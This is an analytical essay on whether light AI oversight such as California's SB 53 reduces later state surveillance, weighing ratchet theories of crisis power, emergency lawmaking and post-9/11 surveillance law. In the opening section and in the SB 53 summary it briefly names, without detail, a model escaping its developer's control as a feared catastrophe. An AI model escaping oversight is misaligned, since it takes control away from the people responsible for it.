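# Would modest AI oversight now prevent harsher surveillance after an AI catastrophe?

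## The argument, the objection and what each must show

AI oversight is the legal duties that governments place on companies that build artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few developers that can afford to train them. Supporters of oversight fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Some opponents fear the oversight more, because they expect a state that starts by watching AI companies to end up watching the people who use AI.

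The prevention argument, a reply to those opponents, is that modest AI oversight now reduces the total intrusion people will suffer by averting a disaster or softening the response to one. Modest oversight means duties on the few developers of the most capable models, such as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and allowing outside testing. Surveillance means collecting information about people, such as AI users or the public, rather than about companies and their models.

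A safety advocate asks for a law that makes AI developers publish safety plans. A civil libertarian objects that states seldom give up a power once they have it, and that records about companies tend to become records about their customers. The advocate shares this worry but argues that it supports the law. After an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands, a frightened legislature will want to know who asked which chatbot for what, and it will turn to emergency powers, which let a government bypass its ordinary procedures in a declared or asserted crisis. The advocate concludes that anyone who values privacy should want the mild law now. The civil libertarian answers that the same reasoning would also support the next law and the one after it.

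Written out, the advocate's case has four premises:

1. A serious AI disaster is possible.
2. Governments answer disasters with intrusive powers.
3. Modest oversight makes the disaster less likely, or makes the response to it milder.
4. The oversight's own cost to liberty is smaller than the intrusion it prevents.

Premise 3 combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. Safety plans might stop some attacks but have no influence on what a legislature does after one they fail to stop. Or a country with an experienced AI regulator might react calmly to a disaster that the regulator did nothing to prevent.

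A little arithmetic keeps the two claims separate. Let C be the loss of liberty that the oversight itself causes. Let p₀ be the chance of a disaster without oversight and p₁ the chance with it, and let H₀ and H₁ be the amount of intrusion that follows a disaster in each case. The prevention argument succeeds when

C < (p₀ − p₁) × H₀ + p₁ × (H₀ − H₁)

The first product is the intrusion people escape because the disaster never happens. The second is the intrusion they escape through a milder response when it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crackdown would impose 100 units of intrusion and that oversight cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 4%. That saves one unit on average. If the oversight also softens the crackdown to 90 units, it saves another 0.4. But the second product can be negative. The government might reuse the new reporting channels in its crackdown, which would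 be an example of scope creep, the spread of a power to purposes or people it was not created for. If that raised the intrusion to 130 units, the second product would be −1.2, and people would end up worse off even if the oversight itself imposed no intrusion.

The no-stopping-point objection is that fear of a later crackdown can justify any control, and then the next one. Nobody can observe p₀ or H₀, so an advocate who imagines a bad enough crackdown can make almost any C look small. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, describes one such chain of controls: monitoring of graphics chips, then of ordinary processors (which can also train AI), then an end to encryption, then watchdogs at every chip factory and a lookout for large draws of electricity. His chain starts with trying to stop anyone, anywhere, from training a dangerous system, which is a far larger goal than a published safety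 plan. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* warns that fear of AI "will legitimize permanent emergency governance". A Winter 2025 article in the British magazine New Humanist gives a more moderate version, in which experts in some future panic dismiss public input, judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries. The article warns that "Panics fade, but laws linger," but still favors action within democratic limits.

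The advocate therefore has to show two things. The first is that governments respond to disasters by taking powers over people, since a crackdown on AI companies alone would not threaten a chatbot user's privacy. The second is that the modest law changes p or H by enough to matter. The objector has to show that passing the first control makes the next one more likely. It isn't enough to show that the same reasoning could justify further controls, because many arguments could be extended that way and never are.

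### Who has made the argument, and what they predicted

The best-known statements of the argument followed the defeat of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter, called it the lightest-touch bill its opponents were ever going to get and predicted that they would regret their victory. He expected a turn to "use-based" regulation, an ever-growing list of things that businesses deploying AI must do or prevent. He also warned that after a catastrophe events could spin out of control and "draconian restrictions could result". He argued that only developers could hope to prevent disasters "without massive intrusions into everything". He did not refer to surveillance more directly than that, or say what the intrusions would be or whom they would affect.

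Dean Ball, a policy writer who welcomed the veto, shared the first of those fears. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), he pointed out that California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. This is a kind of paperwork about users, though it applies to firms seeking government business.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the argument in *The case for targeted regulation* in October 2024. It said governments had eighteen months to act and warned that delay might bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation that hampers progress" and also fails to prevent the risks. The company asked for published safety policies, some way of checking them, incentives to make them good, and rules as "surgical" as possible. Its warning was about bad regulation of AI companies, and the post doesn't mention surveillance of people. Anthropic also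 had a stake, as one of the firms that clumsy rules would affect.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) argued against three writers, Ball among them, who accepted that AI could cause mass-casualty events but opposed the bills aimed at those events. His example was New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's signature. It applied to developers spending at least $100 million on training and required them to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate precautions of their own choosing. Salib thought the critics' complaints about vague terms and overstretched regulators would apply to any law. He wrote that if such bills failed, the likely result was "worse law or no law at all".

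That prediction is weaker than people sometimes think. "No law at all" is the opposite of a crackdown, and he expected the worse law to come from ordinary legislation, because he considered the average AI bill technologically illiterate. His reasoning doesn't involve panic or emergency powers. He supports premise 4 by explaining why these particular bills place only a light burden on the companies they cover, but he offers no support for premise 2.

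AI executives seem to believe premise 1 and at least part of premise 2. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that they were planning for the aftermath of a major incident. *AI灾难将在一年内发生？* ("Will an AI disaster happen within a year?") (卜), a Chinese-language account of that report, says that several industry insiders expected such an incident within six to twelve months, and that companies were briefing members of Congress to try to shape the laws that would follow. The measures under discussion included a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and emergency off-switches. All of these would bind developers, and in that account the backlash the industry expects does not affect users' privacy.

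Kevin Frazier, another of the writers Salib was answering, shares premise 2 with the advocates. In *Beware of panic policies*, Frazier (2026) agreed that panic produces bad law but concluded that legislators should hold back. By October he had gone further, arguing in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) that growing concern about AI catastrophe threatens to normalize officials' use of emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. If he is right, warnings of a future crackdown may themselves help to bring one on, an effect the prevention argument leaves out.

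Explicit claims about surveillance are rarer, and the clearest one comes from the defense of a plan that goes well beyond modest oversight. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor reported that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. In the discussion under a critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a commenter defending the plan as one of its authors asked whether surveillance would be any less bad under the alternatives, Plans B, C and D, and thought the possibilities there were "even worse".

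This is the right kind of comparison, since it weighs one level of intrusion against another. But Plan A includes government inspection of chip factories and data centers, software that would let either country halt the chips, and an end to the training of new open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Even if the commenter is correct, that would not show that a law requiring safety plans and incident reports would prevent surveillance. The published record therefore contains several forecasts of harsher rules for companies and one comparison of surveillance under much larger schemes. The claim that a modest law would lead to less surveillance of people still needs evidence.

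### What a modest law requires: California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the American law closest to modest oversight. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert working group on frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm ZwillGen lists the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped: safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties tied to computing cost. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

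The statute, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. The statute targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

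| Duty | Who bears it | Who receives the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large frontier developers | The public, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | The public |
| Summarize risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
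| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous internal channel | The Attorney General, federal authorities or managers |

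Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking the reporting and publication rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law does not require outside testing. A large developer must describe its approach to using third-party assessors, but that approach could presumably be minimal.

Critics who want stronger oversight say the law is too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed the group of workers it protects. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents; others must rely on older whistleblower law. The Progressive's opinion piece *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) complained that companies must report catastrophes but no government body has the power to act on them. It called for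 authority to shut down a dangerous system and for crisis legislation, both prepared in advance. California has since begun to move in that direction. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that Newsom asked state agencies in September for recommendations on mandatory verification and kill switches. His office announced next steps in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

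A civil libertarian will care most about what SB 53 requires companies to collect about users, which is almost nothing. No provision requires a developer to check who its users are, or to keep their conversations, scan them or give the state access to them. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and a statement of whether internal use of the model was involved.

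There are still two indirect routes to surveillance of users. First, when a user has caused an incident, the short description in the report might identify that person, and officials may pass the report on to the federal government. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders could not easily find out how often this happens. Second, the safety framework must explain how the developer identifies critical incidents, and a company could decide that the best way is to read its customers' chats, which the law neither requires nor forbids. Scope creep would probably begin with these openings, though they are small compared with what a legislature might create deliberately.

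### What harsher surveillance could mean

"Surveillance after an AI disaster" covers several different measures, and a government could adopt some without the others:

- Identity checks on AI users. A person would have to prove who they are before using a capable model, much as people do when they open a bank account.
- Scanning of conversations. Companies would have a legal duty to search chats for signs of dangerous activity and report what they find. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, discusses proposals of this kind and points to American precedents in the Bank Secrecy Act and the laws against child sexual abuse material, which make private companies keep records or report to the authorities.
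- Monitoring of computing customers. Chip sellers and data centers would verify who buys or rents large amounts of computing power, and tell the government.
- Warrantless access to logs. Police or intelligence agencies would read stored conversations without a judge's approval. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the Supreme Court typically protects reasonable expectations of privacy under the Fourth Amendment, and that people may reasonably expect to use AI tools without government surveillance.

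SB 53 requires none of them. The line between overseeing companies and watching people is less clear elsewhere. SB 1047, which its supporters called light-touch, contained "know your customer" rules for data centers, which belong under the third item. Ball complained that this provision barely came up in the public debate. Most customers for computing on that scale are companies, so the rule would have affected few private individuals, but it shows that a bill with a mild reputation can contain a measure from the harsher list.

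Some of these measures have also arrived without a catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), defended Plan A against critics who called it a "global panopticon". He noted that in January 2026 the Trump administration had imposed bank-style identity checks on AI chip customers and their own customers, with hardly any protest. He added that OpenAI already reviewed users' chats and debated whether to call the police about some of them. Plan A, by contrast, would have consumer AI services keep no user data. A crackdown cannot take away privacy that people have already lost, so in the prevention argument H₀ should count only what a disaster would add.

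Alexander also distinguishes two burdens of regulation that premise 4 treats as one. The first falls directly on whatever the government regulates. The second comes from enforcement, as when a ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. He expects AI chip rules to bring little of the second and compares them to the American controls on Xanax and Adderall, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection while, in his view, most other people notice nothing. The comparison is good for factories, but by his own description, pharmacies must also enter each sale to a customer in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the controls put patients on record too.

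## Theories of how crises change state power

Premise 2 of the prevention argument is that governments respond to disasters with intrusive powers. It rests on a well-known theory that the economist Robert Higgs set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US federal government grew during the two world wars and the Great Depression. Higgs described a ratchet effect, in which powers grow in a crisis and then shrink only partway back. According to the Independent Institute's summary of the book, the federal government grew threefold to sixfold between 1900 and the 1980s by the usual measures.

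Higgs thought such measures missed the most important change. He used "big government" for a state that spends a lot on its traditional jobs, and "Big Government" for one that makes more of the decisions people used to make for themselves. A country at war that needs more soldiers, for example, can raise their pay until enough people volunteer, or it can conscript people. Both use resources, but only conscription widens the state's authority. After an AI-assisted attack, a government could likewise hire more investigators or order every AI company to search its customers' chats, but only the order would be the kind of growth Higgs set out to explain.

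### The ratchet, stage by stage

Higgs drew the ratchet as a line on a graph, with time along the bottom and the size of government up the side. The book's description of the graph, which Lanke (2014) quotes, has five stages:

1. Precrisis normality. Government grows at a steady rate for reasons that have nothing to do with a crisis.
2. Expansion. A crisis begins and the government's authority jumps.
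3. Maturity. The new powers stay at their peak.
4. Retrenchment. The crisis passes and the government gives up much of what it took.
5. Postcrisis normality. Steady growth resumes from a higher starting point.

Government would have grown somewhat without the crisis, so a simple before-and-after comparison proves little. Higgs instead compared government's actual size with the size it would have reached had precrisis growth continued. For a ratchet to exist, the actual size must exceed the hypothetical one when retrenchment ends and stay above it indefinitely. If the two met again, the crisis would have had no permanent effect. Nobody can observe the hypothetical size, so the theory is hard to confirm or refute.

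Higgs argues that government authority jumps in a crisis partly because the public wants the government to "do something" and has little patience for debate. In 1932 Felix Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice, complained of "hurriedly concocted" measures whose supporters regarded any plea for deliberation as obstruction. Officials also have preferences of their own, and an emergency leaves them freer to act on them. But emergency policies are expensive, and support falls as people notice the cost. Taxes are easy to notice, while the cost of commands is harder to add up because people give something up without receiving a bill. Conscription, for example, makes an army look cheap in the budget because the conscripts bear much of the cost themselves.

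Higgs was writing mainly about economic controls, but his reasoning also applies to surveillance. A legal duty to scan chats would cost the treasury little. AI companies would pay for the software, and users would lose some privacy, a loss that doesn't appear in any public accounts. If Higgs is right about why governments prefer commands, a government under pressure to act would find this measure attractive.

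Higgs gave several reasons why state power only partly retreats after a crisis. New agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them. Higgs accepted this explanation but thought it too narrow, since it can't explain why courts changed their reading of the Constitution. Laws and precedents also outlast the crisis that produced them. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president power over gold and foreign exchange. In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard.

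The reason Higgs stressed most was a change in people's beliefs. Citizens living under emergency controls find that elections still take place and newspapers still publish, so the people who predicted tyranny lose credibility. Officials get better at running the controls, which then cause less annoyance, and some people build careers on them. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008), Higgs cited a biographer of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war during the Second World War. The biographer wrote that wartime service gave a generation of educated Americans "a taste for power", which they took back to their law offices and classrooms. Higgs was replying to economists who had looked for the ratchet in government spending and sometimes failed to find it.

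This last mechanism should worry supporters of modest oversight, because it could operate without a disaster. If SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, is in force for ten years and nobody's privacy suffers, the civil libertarians who warned against it will seem to have exaggerated, and a more intrusive bill may meet less resistance.

Other countries provide a partial check on the theory. In a 2014 discussion on the economics website Econlib, participants argued over Sweden, which the economist Tyler Cowen had apparently cited as a country that acquired a large state while staying out of both world wars. One participant replied that Sweden had experienced the wartime crises without fighting, and that its government retreated only partly after 1945. That may be true, but if a neutral country counts as having had the crisis, it is hard to find one that didn't. *Endogenous Ratcheting*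 (Novak, 2025) restates the theory for more recent crises and cites evidence of permanent growth in the public sector. However, Higgs considered size an inadequate measure, and a larger public sector need not be more intrusive.

### The case against panic and ratchets

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject most of this. Their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007) defends judges who defer to the executive in emergencies and answers critics who say frightened governments overreact and then keep the powers they took.

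In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) argued against the ratchet theory, which holds that executive power grows in emergencies and does not shrink afterward. They argued that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets executive power rise but stops it from falling. They also found it implausible that rational people would keep consenting to temporary measures that always turned out to be permanent. They thought long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than emergencies do, and that people who see a ratchet overlook opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

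The complaint about a missing mechanism is weak against Higgs, who described several, but it has more force against the critics' main target, the claim that constitutional protections erode with every emergency. The critics' point about rights is stronger. The United States fought two world wars and a long cold war in the 20th century, yet Americans had more legal protection for speech and against discrimination at the end of the century than at the beginning. A ratchet on civil liberties can't have been the dominant force over that period, though it might still operate in a narrower area such as surveillance.

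A year later, in *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004), a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, they conceded that emergencies enlarge what is politically possible and argued that the results are often good. They credited the Great Depression with Social Security, labor regulation and the administrative state, and the First World War with the income tax (although the constitutional amendment that permitted it dates from 1913). Posner and Vermeule may be right that the country is better off with these innovations, but all of them outlasted the crises they came from. That weakens their earlier case, because it is hard to reconcile with the view that crises leave no permanent increase in state power.

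*Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) makes the fullest case against the view that panic drives emergency laws. It examines three laws that followed terrorist attacks. Three days after September 11, Congress authorized military force, but only against those responsible for the attacks and those who harbored them. The White House had asked for authority to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Congress also refused a last-minute request to add the words "in the United States", which would have expressly allowed military force at home. The Patriot Act also gave the administration less than it requested. In Britain, after the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked Parliament to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days instead of 14. Members of his own party rebelled, and Parliament settled on 28 days.

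Vermeule offered two explanations. The first comes from bargaining theory, in which the more impatient side makes the larger concessions. An attack makes legislators impatient, but it may make the president more so, since the public will blame the president for delay and each legislator only a little. The second concerns fear, which he thought has no fixed political direction. He cited experiments by psychologists who reminded people of their own deaths and then asked about politics. In one, the reminder increased support for the Patriot Act and for extreme military force among conservatives but not among liberals. Fear may also produce what he called a libertarian panic, in which people become more afraid of the government.

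Three laws are a small sample, as Vermeule acknowledged, and what they show depends largely on what they are compared with. He compared them mainly with what executives requested, and also with what a rational legislature would have granted. The prevention argument needs a different comparison, because H is the intrusion people suffer after a disaster beyond what they would otherwise have had. By that standard, the British police gained the power to detain people for twice as long. Vermeule also wrote that executives usually receive more authority in emergencies, so a civil libertarian could accept his whole account and still expect a crackdown. Requests may also influence what seems reasonable. Twenty-eight days sounds moderate beside the 90 requested, and Tushnet suspected politicians of exploiting anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against the first one mentioned.

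In a footnote, Vermeule noted that the Bush administration got almost everything it proposed in the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which Congress passed after the immediate emergency. He suggested that the pressures that had restrained the executive might have faded by then, though he also offered other explanations, such as the administration having asked for less. If he is right about the pressures, estimates of H should extend well beyond the first few months after a crisis.

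Reviewers disagreed with *Terror in the Balance* on other grounds. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* called the book's replies to the panic and ratchet theories cogent but criticized "a certain legerdemain" in its framing of the debate. A harsher review judged the book's foundations weak "empirically, theoretically and comparatively" and objected that it reduces civil libertarians to people who see only panic.

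Both sides of this debate accept that officials often enter a crisis already wanting certain powers. Higgs believed emergencies free them to act on those wishes. Posner and Vermeule, following Tushnet, described officials who, before September 11, valued civil liberties less than most Americans did, and who used the more fluid politics after the attacks to enact their preferences. Predictions of a crackdown should therefore consider which powers officials already want and which of those are already in draft laws.

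### Why drafts matter when a window opens

Political scientists have studied this question as part of research on agenda setting. They use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces the idea to John Kingdon, who described policymaking as three separate streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that the problem stream is the recognition that something needs attention, the policy stream is the set of proposals that experts and officials develop, and the politics stream includes elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. A policy window is a short period in which the streams come together and a major change becomes possible.

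A disaster can transform the problem and politics streams overnight, but a bill takes longer to draft, so legislators in a hurry tend to take what is already in the policy stream. According to Brookings, the strongest proposals are "thoroughly thought out, technically viable, and easily implementable", qualities that are hard to achieve in a fortnight. A draft can also be reused years later. In one of Higgs's examples, the War Labor Board adopted a set of rights for trade unions during the First World War. Congress wrote much the same rights into the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1933, and after the Supreme Court struck that law down, it enacted them again in 1935.

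Not every disaster has this effect. Thomas Birkland, who developed the theory of focusing events, warned in *The World Changed Today* (Birkland, 2004) that even the window opened by September 11 would not automatically produce new policy. According to the summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, his earlier book *After Disaster* linked the attention a problem receives to news coverage and the amount of damage. Mowl, summarizing his work for a university course, adds that highly visible, concentrated events mobilize people more easily than complicated technical failures with diffuse effects. Oil spills have repeatedly driven American oil-spill policy. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant gave an existing antinuclear movement a rallying cry, and regulators tightened operator training afterwards. Mowl's claim that the accident had no real effect on policy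 is therefore too sweeping, but the contrast with oil spills is still useful.

Legislators may also resist extreme proposals. Vermeule cites research by the economist Matthew Kahn, who found that members of Congress were less likely to vote for environmental bills tied to famous disasters, apparently in part because those bills were extreme.

The political response to an AI catastrophe would probably depend heavily on the type of disaster. If someone used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, people would ask who else was having similar conversations, and proposals to monitor users would gain support. If a model escaped its developer's control, attention would turn to the developer. The prevention argument is about surveillance of people, so it applies mostly to disasters caused by misuse.

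Drafts already exist for measures aimed at developers (shutdown authority and mandatory verification) and for measures aimed at users (identity checks and chat scanning). A modest oversight law could soften the response to a catastrophe by giving legislators a developer-focused statute that they can quickly amend. But the drafts aimed at users would remain, and after a misuse disaster, legislators might well amend the statute and adopt those drafts too.

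A bad response to a crisis may make a later disaster more likely. In work on Hurricane Katrina, Birkland found that the national focus on homeland security after September 11 had reduced attention to natural hazards, which helped erode the government's ability to manage disasters.

### How modest action can remove the demand for stricter law

Unlike the theories so far, an economic theory of pre-emption explains why a government might not take new powers. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies restrain themselves to prevent stricter regulation. This can work because political campaigns are expensive. Citizens who want a pollution law must inform themselves, organize and lobby, and they will do so only if the law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs.

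A simplified version needs three quantities. Let S be the value of a strict law to the public, V the value of the restraint that companies already practice, and K the cost of organizing. People campaign when

S − V > K

Suppose S is 30 and K is 10. If companies do nothing, V is zero and a campaign is worthwhile. If they clean up enough to raise V to 20, the remaining gain of 10 only equals the cost, so the campaign never starts. Maxwell and colleagues compare this to a company keeping a rival out of its market, except that the company succeeds by making its rival better off. They also tested part of the theory using data on releases of toxic chemicals. Where membership in conservation groups increased, which they took as a sign of a greater threat of regulation, companies reduced their releases. This shows that companies respond to the threat, but it doesn't show that the reductions prevented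 a law.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, likewise saw self-regulation as a potentially powerful way for an industry to forestall government rules. A modest law can do the same. If SB 53 satisfies people who would otherwise campaign for a licensing system, it has forestalled that system, even though SB 53 is mandatory. Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast after the veto of SB 1047 fits this logic.

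The theory also implies that pre-emption will fail when organizing becomes easy or a strict law becomes much more valuable, and a disaster would do both at once. Suppose an attack raises S from 30 to 100 and cuts K from 10 to 2, because news coverage replaces most of the organizing work. Restraint worth 20 would then leave a gap of 80, and companies would have to raise V to 98 to prevent a campaign. The attack might also convince people that the restraint had been worthless, which would lower V just when companies needed it to be high. Modest oversight could therefore be quite good at preventing stricter laws in ordinary times but almost useless for that purpose after a disaster.

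Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, showed that governments may adopt weak voluntary agreements because political opposition makes environmental taxes impossible. Such an agreement doesn't pre-empt a stricter measure, since none was going to pass. But an observer would see a mild rule and no strict law whether or not the mild rule had prevented a strict one, and could easily conclude that it had.

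The theory also assumes that the restraint gives the public what it wants. Safety plans and incident reports may satisfy people who worry about careless developers. But people who fear that a neighbor will use a chatbot to cause harm want the neighbor watched, and a safety plan does little for them. Developers could reduce demand for surveillance by blocking dangerous requests. They could also reduce it by monitoring users themselves, but users would then lose their privacy anyway.

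### Putting numbers on the argument

These theories bear on different parts of the earlier inequality. Its two savings, from a less likely disaster and from a milder response, add up to p₀H₀ − p₁H₁, where p is the chance of a disaster and H the intrusion that follows, without oversight (0) or with it (1). The cost to liberty, C, also has two parts. Let m be the intrusion of the modest rules as enacted, and g their expected growth if no disaster occurs. Early oversight lowers total intrusion if

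p₀H₀ − p₁H₁ > m + g

In an illustrative case, p₀ is 0.20, H₀ is 100, p₁ is 0.15 and m + g is 5. Without oversight, expected intrusion is 0.20 × 100 = 20 units. With oversight, it is 5 units from the rules plus 0.15 × H₁ from the response to a disaster. This total is less than 20 only if H₁ is below 100. The five-percentage-point reduction in the chance of disaster exactly offsets the intrusion from the rules, so oversight lowers expected intrusion only if the response is also at least slightly milder.

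If oversight does nothing to reduce the chance of disaster, p₁ is also 0.20 and H₁ must be below 75. The whole benefit then has to come from making the response to a disaster more than a quarter milder, which is a large reduction to expect when legislators may blame the oversight law for failing.

| Illustrative case | p₁ | H₁ | Intrusion saved, before costs | Net result after m + g = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
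| Disaster less likely, response milder | 0.15 | 80 | 8 | Gain of 3 |
| Disaster less likely, response unchanged | 0.15 | 100 | 5 | Break-even |
| Disaster equally likely, response milder | 0.20 | 75 | 5 | Break-even |
| Disaster less likely, response harsher | 0.15 | 120 | 2 | Loss of 3 |
| Disaster equally likely, response harsher | 0.20 | 120 | −4 | Loss of 9 |

The last two rows allow for scope creep, in which the early rules provide the means for a later crackdown, much as the 1917 act gave Roosevelt power over gold. For instance, if companies have built systems to detect dangerous use, a government could order them to share the findings. If scope creep raises H₁ to 120, people are worse off than with no oversight, even though a disaster is less likely. To break even, oversight would have to cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 12.5%.

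Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* calls this kind of objection a perversity argument, which holds that a precaution worsens the risk it was meant to reduce. He distinguishes it from futility and jeopardy arguments. Here, a futility argument would hold that oversight changes neither p nor H, and a jeopardy argument would hold that m + g exceeds what the oversight saves. He also describes opponents who accept that a risk is real but would rather deal with it afterwards. In this debate, they would leave AI developers alone and limit emergency powers.

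The limits would change the calculation considerably. Suppose the 100 units of H₀ consist of 20 units a year during a two-year emergency, followed by 3 units a year for the next 20 years from the leftover powers that Higgs described. Then 60 of the 100 units come after the emergency. A sunset clause that reliably ended the new powers after two years would reduce H₀ to 40. If H₁ were also 40, the same modest law would prevent 0.05 × 40 = 2 units of intrusion and still add 5. The better a country is at ending emergency powers, the weaker the privacy case for early oversight becomes, although the case for preventing deaths is unaffected.

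The inequality also limits how much harm the rules themselves can do and still be justified. Even oversight that made disasters impossible would prevent at most p₀H₀ of expected harm, or 20 units in this example, so the argument can't justify rules that do more harm than that. The limit rises with the estimates of p₀ and H₀. Someone who accepts Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future technology would devastate civilization by default, would put p₀ close to 1, which would raise the limit to nearly 100.

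## Surveillance in the United States after 11 September 2001

People who predict a crackdown after an AI disaster most often cite the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States already had a law and a special court to control government surveillance, so the case shows what can happen to existing oversight after a disaster. Those controls restrained the government, while a law like SB 53 restrains companies. The case is therefore better evidence about H, the intrusion that follows a disaster, than about whether oversight makes a disaster less likely.

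### The law before the attacks

For decades, presidents ordered national security wiretaps on their own authority. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Senator Frank Church of Idaho investigated how the intelligence agencies had used this freedom. The Church Committee found that the FBI had tried to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups and that the CIA had opened Americans' mail. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had for decades received copies of telegrams from the companies that carried them.

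Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a court that could issue warrants for electronic surveillance inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The fullest official account of what followed is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. According to the report, the court at first approved only individual warrants, each for a specific person, place, account or device. Its judges met in secret and heard only from government lawyers.

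The 1978 Act also provided for emergencies. The Attorney General could start a wiretap and apply for the warrant within 24 hours. Congress had also considered wartime, and allowed the government to conduct surveillance without warrants for only 15 days after a declaration of war.

In the 1990s Congress twice declined to expand wiretapping powers much after actual or suspected terrorism. The bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995 killed 168 people. President Bill Clinton asked for broader wiretapping powers, but Congress left most of them out of the antiterrorism law it passed a year later. In July 1996 a bomb exploded at the Atlanta Olympics, and a passenger jet, TWA Flight 800, blew up off Long Island. Many people at first thought the jet's explosion was terrorism. The House passed another antiterrorism bill on August 2. According to the Electronic Privacy Information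 Center (EPIC), the House removed the bill's wiretapping provisions after civil liberties groups protested.

These refusals are evidence that premise 2 does not always hold. An AI incident on the scale of the Oklahoma City bombing might produce a much smaller H than one that kills thousands.

### Which parts of the Patriot Act were new

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, only 45 days after the attacks, as Nojeim and Edgar (2005) noted in testimony for the American Civil Liberties Union. According to the legal literature described in *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I*, the Bush administration rushed the bill through Congress without the usual procedure. In *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005), a New York Law School professor complained that most House Democrats received no copy until shortly before the vote, and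 recalled that many observers saw the bill as a collection of extreme proposals that had repeatedly failed.

That description comes from a critic, but it fits the theory that legislators in a hurry use drafts they already have. Several of the most disputed sections also altered powers that already existed:

| Section | What the law allowed before | What the Patriot Act changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
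| 201 | Wiretaps in criminal cases for a fixed list of serious crimes | Added terrorism crimes to the list |
| 206 | Roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, in criminal cases | Allowed them in foreign intelligence cases |
| 215 | Court orders for four kinds of business to release records about suspected foreign agents | Extended the orders to "any tangible things" and dropped the need for facts about the person |

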